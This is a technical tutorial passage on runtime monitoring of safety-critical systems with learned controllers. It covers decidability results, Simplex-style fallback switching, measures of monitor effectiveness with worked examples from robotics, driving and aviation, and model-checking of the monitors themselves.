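An algorithm can monitor a finite-state system, though it may take too long. With continuous time or unbounded numbers, some questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every input.

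| Question | Input | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is the current verdict? | K has unbounded integers or reals | undecidable |
| What is the current verdict? | timed automata for K, the property and its negation | computable |
| What is the current verdict? | a timed automaton for the property only | not computable |
| Is the property monitorable? | a deterministic timed automaton, with full observation | decidable |
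| Is the property monitorable? | a nondeterministic timed automaton, with full observation | undecidable |
| Is the property monitorable? | timed automata for the property and its negation | open |
| Will the observer know of every hidden error within *D* seconds? | a timed automaton for the system | decidable |
| Is it impossible for the observer ever to learn that a hidden event has occurred? | a timed automaton for the system | undecidable |

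The first result holds because monitoring is at least as hard as model checking, which, as Cimatti and colleagues note in the slides for the 2021 paper, is undecidable for infinite-state systems. In practice, the program may fail to find an answer. For example, if K includes a counter that grows forever, its traces never repeat a state, and neither the bounded search nor the full model checker can find such a trace.

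Grosen and colleagues prove the result in the third row by considering the verdict before any observation. The verdict "true" is then correct exactly when the automaton accepts every timed trace, and no algorithm can decide this for nondeterministic timed automata. An algorithm also cannot always construct the missing automaton for the negation, because for some timed automata no such automaton exists. MITL avoids the problem, since the negation of an MITL formula is another MITL formula. Whether monitorability is decidable for MITL was open when they wrote, but the syntactic test by Amara and colleagues settles the question for many formulas.

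The last two rows concern the observer's knowledge. Bollig shows that checking ordinary timed formulas against a timed automaton is decidable, but becomes undecidable when the operator "the observer knows" is added. It is undecidable even for the single fixed formula G ¬Know(O *s*), which means that the observer never learns that a hidden event *s* has occurred.

His proof starts from an arbitrary nondeterministic timed automaton A and builds a system in which every finite timed sequence can follow the hidden event *s*. A sequence can also occur without *s*, but only if A accepts it. An observer who sees a sequence that A rejects therefore knows that *s* has occurred. So *s* always stays undetected if and only if A accepts every finite timed sequence, and whether A does so is undecidable.

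Whether a monitor can detect every error within a fixed delay remains decidable because, as in the finite-state case, a pair of runs is enough to show that it can't. An engineer can therefore check before deployment whether a monitor will detect every cracked rotor within 5 seconds, but has no general method for checking that a monitor could never detect one. At run time, the timed algorithm can still compute what follows from the observations so far.

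### Why the stored formula can grow

A finite-state monitor has a fixed number of possible belief sets, but quantifier elimination puts no limit on the length of a formula. Kallwies and colleagues give an example in which no method could. At each step, an unknown input *i* between 0 and 1 changes two numbers:

*x* becomes *x* + *i*, and *y* becomes 2*y* + *i*.

Both *x* and *y* start at 0. After one step, the possible pairs (*x*, *y*) form a line segment. Each later unknown input stretches the set in a new direction, because each input has been doubled in *y* a different number of times. After *n* ≥ 2 unknown inputs, the set is a polygon with 2*n* edges. An exact description has to include every edge, since a later reading of *x* and *y* could fall just inside or outside any of them.

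A monitor with fixed memory must sometimes approximate. Kallwies and colleagues keep the linear equations between variables and replace the remaining constraints with a lowest and a highest value for each variable. The approximation contains every possible state, so it never causes a wrong verdict, but the monitor may output "?" when the exact constraints would have allowed a verdict.

The monitor was tested on recordings of two car trips, with a specification of about 50 equations that checks exhaust emissions. When 20% of the readings were replaced with intervals of 7% either side of the true value, the monitor still reached the correct verdict on both trips. It took 25 milliseconds per reading on average, however long the trip. When readings were missing altogether, the monitor needed an assumption to reach any verdict. If it assumed that values such as speed and altitude change little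 between readings, it gave the correct result with up to 4% of the readings missing.

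## Acting on verdicts and measuring whether the monitor helps

A verdict makes a vehicle safer only if something acts on it. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft handed control to a pilot or another fail-safe, but the analysis did not cover what happened after the handover. Deciding what takes over, and when, needs as much design work as the monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

Most designs follow the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from 1994 and originally served to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

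- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, in this case the learned one,
- a safe controller that is simple enough to analyse,
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in control.

The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one, and Zheng and colleagues consider this difference fundamental to Simplex. A car's safe controller may only be able to brake, as long as it brakes reliably. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends the design for aircraft because engineers can't trace a network's code back to written requirements. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the switch should keep this from affecting safety.

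The learned controller can act freely only in states from which the safe controller can recover. Engineers rarely know this set exactly, so they use a smaller region in which they can guarantee recovery. If the region is much too small, the monitor often switches to the safe controller when there is no danger. To address this, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer compute a region for the current situation during the run and choose between several safe controllers (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). On a path-following robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to avoid unnecessary switches, and extends such cooperation to perception.

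### What each verdict justifies

A Simplex switch needs more than the verdict for G ¬*collision* to decide when to intervene. During normal driving this verdict is "?", because a collision is possible but not certain, so a switch that intervened at every "?" would never let the car move. Waiting for "false" might leave the intervention too late, because when K includes the safe controller, "false" means that even that controller can't prevent the collision. There may still be time to act if K describes only the learned controller, as on the bottling line, where a recovery process outside the model could remove the faulty bottle.

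Monitoring a statement about the next step is more useful. One such statement, *may_continue*, is true if the safe controller will still be able to recover at the next step, whatever the network commands now. If the software resets the monitor at every step, each verdict is about the present state.

| Verdict on *may_continue* | What it establishes | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| true | under K, the statement holds in every state the system could be in | leaving the learned controller in charge until the next step |
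| false | under K, the statement fails in every state the system could be in | switching to the safe controller |
| inconclusive | the statement holds in some possible states and fails in others | switching, or another precaution that is safe in all of them |
| out-of-model | K or an observation is wrong | switching to a fallback that doesn't depend on what has failed |

If the vehicle starts in a recoverable state and K is true, this rule keeps it recoverable. A "true" verdict guarantees that the vehicle will still be recoverable at the next step, and any other verdict triggers a handover of control while recovery is still possible.

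Treating "inconclusive" as permission to continue would break this argument, because the actual state may be one in which the statement fails. But switching at every "?" can make the vehicle useless. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose a robot may drive off only if a gate is closed, and let

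- 1 − β be the probability that the monitor lets it go when the gate is closed,
- α be the probability that the monitor lets it go when the gate is open,
- δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of observations.

Then α + β + δ ≥ 1. If a lorry in front of an open gate gives the same camera images as a closed gate, δ is 0. A monitor that lets the robot go in 95% of cases with a closed gate must also let it go in at least 95% of cases with the lorry. No algorithm can get below this bound with the same images, but a better sensor can lower it. If a contact switch reveals the difference nine times out of ten, δ is 0.9 and the bound drops to 5%.

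An out-of-model verdict means that the guarantees resting on K no longer apply, not that the system has violated the property. The third opening of the delivery drone's hatch, for example, benefited the customer but left the monitor with no basis for further verdicts.

The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has failed. If the camera and the contact switch give conflicting readings about the gate, the robot can stand still, which requires neither sensor. A drone in the air does not have that option, so its designer has to decide in advance which sensors the emergency landing will rely on.

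Switching to the safe controller also changes the system that K describes, so K needs a variable for the active controller. Otherwise, the safe controller's first action could produce an out-of-model verdict. Once the vehicle has recovered, the software can reset the monitor and return control to the network.

### A Simplex system on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two such systems. In both, the learned controller runs in one virtual machine, and the safe controller and the monitor run in another on the same chip. Only the second virtual machine can operate the motors, so a fault or a cyberattack in the first can't bypass the monitor.

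The first system balances a pole on a rotating arm. Its state **x** consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The researchers calculated a matrix P such that the safe controller can recover from every state with **x**ᵀP**x** < 1. The monitor switches to the safe controller when **x**ᵀP**x** reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds keeps the system from switching back and forth. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network made the system less stable, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance.

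This monitor checks the current state rather than the next one, so a single bad command could in principle take the pole beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they left out predicting the next state because computing time was limited and their region was conservative. They varied the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state on the region's boundary, although sampling can't rule one out. The time margin is also narrow, since the network's slowest measured response took 3.976 milliseconds and the control period is 4 milliseconds.

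The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor and measures distances with a laser scanner. Its safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and to 1 m/s in a middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| drive at a wall at about 3 metres per second | the rover stops before the wall |
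| throw a cardboard box in front of the rover | stop command within one 100-millisecond cycle |
| double the network's speed commands to simulate an attack | the zones limit the speed, and the rover finishes the course |

The researchers recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they illustrate the tests with individual runs and don't report failure rates with and without the monitor. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor two metres wide. They justify the small zones by the network's top speed of 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack exceeded that speed. The whole design relies on the laser scanner, and they recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in the company that makes the software separating the two virtual machines.

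### Measures for a monitor

Researchers used a model to calculate the probability of a violation for TaxiNet, but for most vehicles engineers have to test the monitor on runs where they know the true state.

| Measure | Definition | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| missed violations | share of violations without a timely alarm | test runs with few or untypical violations |
| false alarms | share of safe runs with an alarm | counting runs made safe by the alarm itself |
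| delay | time from the violation to the verdict, negative if the verdict comes first | leaving out the time the fallback needs |
| share of time inconclusive | share of steps with the verdict "?" | comparing different properties, since "?" is normal for many |
| rate of out-of-model verdicts | share of runs in which one occurs | an assumption that no observation can contradict |

How much the delay matters depends on the fallback. At 3 metres per second, the rover travels 30 centimetres between two laser readings, before it starts to brake.

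Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure the effect on the whole system instead. They assign each run a safety score S and a mission score M, and define three averages over the test cases:

- *safety gain*: S with the monitor minus S without it,
- *residual hazard*: S with perfect perception minus S with the monitor,
- *availability cost*: M without the monitor minus M with it.

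The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, because S with the monitor cancels out. Safety gain can be negative, for example if a false alarm stops a car in the middle of a motorway.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries, 40 of which would end in a violation without a monitor, and every alarm leads to a safe stop. Each prevented violation and each lost delivery counts as 1.

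| Monitor | Violations prevented | Safe deliveries stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| lenient | 24 | 30 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| strict | 36 | 288 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.288 |
| always stops | 40 | 960 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.960 |

The strict monitor prevents 12 more violations than the lenient one but stops 258 more safe deliveries, or 21.5 for each additional violation prevented. The three measures show this tradeoff, but the choice of monitor also depends on how much harm a violation does. The lenient monitor is probably better if a violation means a scratched wall, but the strict one is better if it means an injured person.

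### Results for perception monitors

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies these measures to a monitor that predicts from the driving conditions whether a network will miss an object. The monitor learns readable rules, such as "on clear nights in city streets with poor visibility, the network is unreliable". The rules are *fuzzy*, meaning an image can match a condition to a degree. An alarm on an image with an error counts towards safety gain, an error without an alarm towards residual hazard, and an alarm without an error towards availability cost.

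The next table counts only dangerous errors, in which the network misses a car directly ahead. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Dangerous errors caught | Expected from random alarms at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 | 4.3 |
| naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 | 5.1 |
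| decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 | 5.2 |
| neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 | 10.1 |
| fuzzy | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 | 0.4 |

Salvi and colleagues' results support their conclusion that their fuzzy monitor doesn't reduce availability, but not their conclusion that it improves safety. The monitor seldom raises a false alarm because it raises few alarms of any kind, and it caught none of the dangerous errors. For all errors, its safety gain was 0.0175, the lowest of the five monitors, with a residual hazard of 0.397 and an availability cost of 0.014. Even with the worst conditions excluded, which the researchers argue left little to gain, the network missed an object in more than 40% of the images. None of the other monitors did clearly better than chance on the dangerous errors either, but there were only 13 such errors, so the test was very unlikely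 to show a difference.

Safety gain and residual hazard should also have the same sum for every monitor, but here the sums range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The researchers may have divided by all 2,626 validation images for some monitors and by only the 87% within the permitted conditions for others, which would explain most of the discrepancy but not the random monitor's figures.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for a network that locates the runway during landing. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images.

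| What the monitor checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the aircraft's position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| image statistics such as brightness | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| the network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The three monitors give similar safety gains, but they are not equally good at telling errors from correct results. The position monitor rejected 23% of the images with an error and 20% of those without one, so it was barely selective. The monitor of internal values rejected 20% of the images with an error and 8% of those without one. Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors and rejected 39% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

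The ranking changed when Guerin and colleagues corrupted the images. Under strong noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The monitor of image statistics rejected every image, while the monitor of internal values caught only about 6% of the errors. An engineer who tested only on clean images would pick the monitor that does worst when the camera fails. Guerin and colleagues therefore require test data that represent the conditions of use.

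Single images also can't show what an intervention achieves, because after a stop nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes simulations that run the same scenario with and without the monitor. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* made this comparison for a simulated car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but it left its lane or crashed in 45 when it relied on the perception networks. The correction method estimates which states could have produced a reading and makes the controller act on the riskiest one. It prevented the violation in 33 of the 45, and these runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

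### Checking the monitor with a model checker

Software errors can also make a monitor fail. To look for them, Cimatti and colleagues export the monitor as an SMV model and check it with nuXmv. The verdicts become ordinary variables, so LTL formulas can describe how they should behave. Let *v_true* and *v_false* mean that the current verdict is "true" and "false", respectively.

The correctness formulas are F *v_true* → φ and F *v_false* → ¬φ. If the monitor ever outputs "true", the property must hold on the whole trace, and if it ever outputs "false", the property must fail. The model checker examines every trace of K, with the reset signal off.

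For resets, the formula is

Xⁿ(*reset* ∧ X(¬*reset* U *v_true*)) → Xⁿφ.

If the monitor receives a reset at step *n* and then reaches "true" before another reset, φ must hold at step *n*. This checks one value of *n* at a time, but an engineer can check every *n* by replacing both occurrences of Xⁿ with a single G in front of the whole implication.

The third check is that verdicts are stable without resets. The paper's formula for this is "always inconclusive, or inconclusive until a conclusive verdict". Every monitor satisfies it, even one that alternates between "true" and "false", because it doesn't restrict what happens after the first conclusive verdict. A formula that does so is

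G(*v_true* → G(*v_true* ∨ *v_out*)),

where *v_out* stands for out-of-model. The engineer needs the same formula for "false", and G(*v_out* → G *v_out*) for out-of-model itself. These checks should cover all observation sequences, including those that contradict K.

A monitor that always outputs "?" passes all of these checks. To find out whether a monitor is useful as well as correct, Cimatti and colleagues extend the search that produced the bottling-line example with a counter that increases at each step where only the monitor with the assumption is conclusive. They then use the model checker to try to prove that the counter stays below 10. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run with at least ten such steps.

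The checks apply to the exported model, and a compiled program may behave differently, as the Prolog version does after an out-of-model verdict. The monitor generator and nuXmv also use the same translation of LTL into automata, so an error in that translation could go unnoticed.

### Testing the assumption

None of this validates K, because the model checker uses K as its description of the world. The version of the robot's monitor that assumed the camera network was always right about the gate would pass every correctness check, since K includes no case where the cameras mistake a lorry for a closed gate.

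To test K, an engineer can replay recorded runs through a monitor for the trivial property "true". Cimatti and colleagues note that this monitor can only return "true" or out-of-model, so it checks only whether the system behaves as K allows. The recordings should include measurements that the vehicle won't have in operation. For example, data from a temporary contact switch on the gate would show the network's mistake about the lorry.

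The number of runs limits how low a breach rate the recordings can support. If 1% of runs broke assumption K, the probability of seeing no breach in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a breach are good evidence that fewer than 1% of runs break K, provided the recordings represent the conditions of use.

In the cruise-control study, the estimated set of states contained the true state for 91.2% of the held-out data, but the safety proof requires 100%. In all 12 scenarios that the method failed to rescue, the set left out the true state for some readings, so the test on recorded data had already shown the weakness behind these failures.

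Recorded runs may contain few faults, so the engineer should also break the assumption deliberately, for example by covering the camera, jamming the contact switch or delaying messages. The test should record whether the monitor outputs "out-of-model", how long this takes, and whether it first gives a wrong "true" or "false".

A model checker can search for the most harmful breaches. The engineer writes a weaker assumption K′ that also allows the suspected fault, such as a network that sometimes mistakes an open gate for a closed one. The monitor still uses K, but the model checker tests F *v_true* → φ on every trace of K′. For the robot at the gate, it would find a run like the one with the lorry, and the engineer could add a sensor or weaken K before the robot is deployed. The search covers only the faults that K′ allows, so someone has to think of those faults beforehand.
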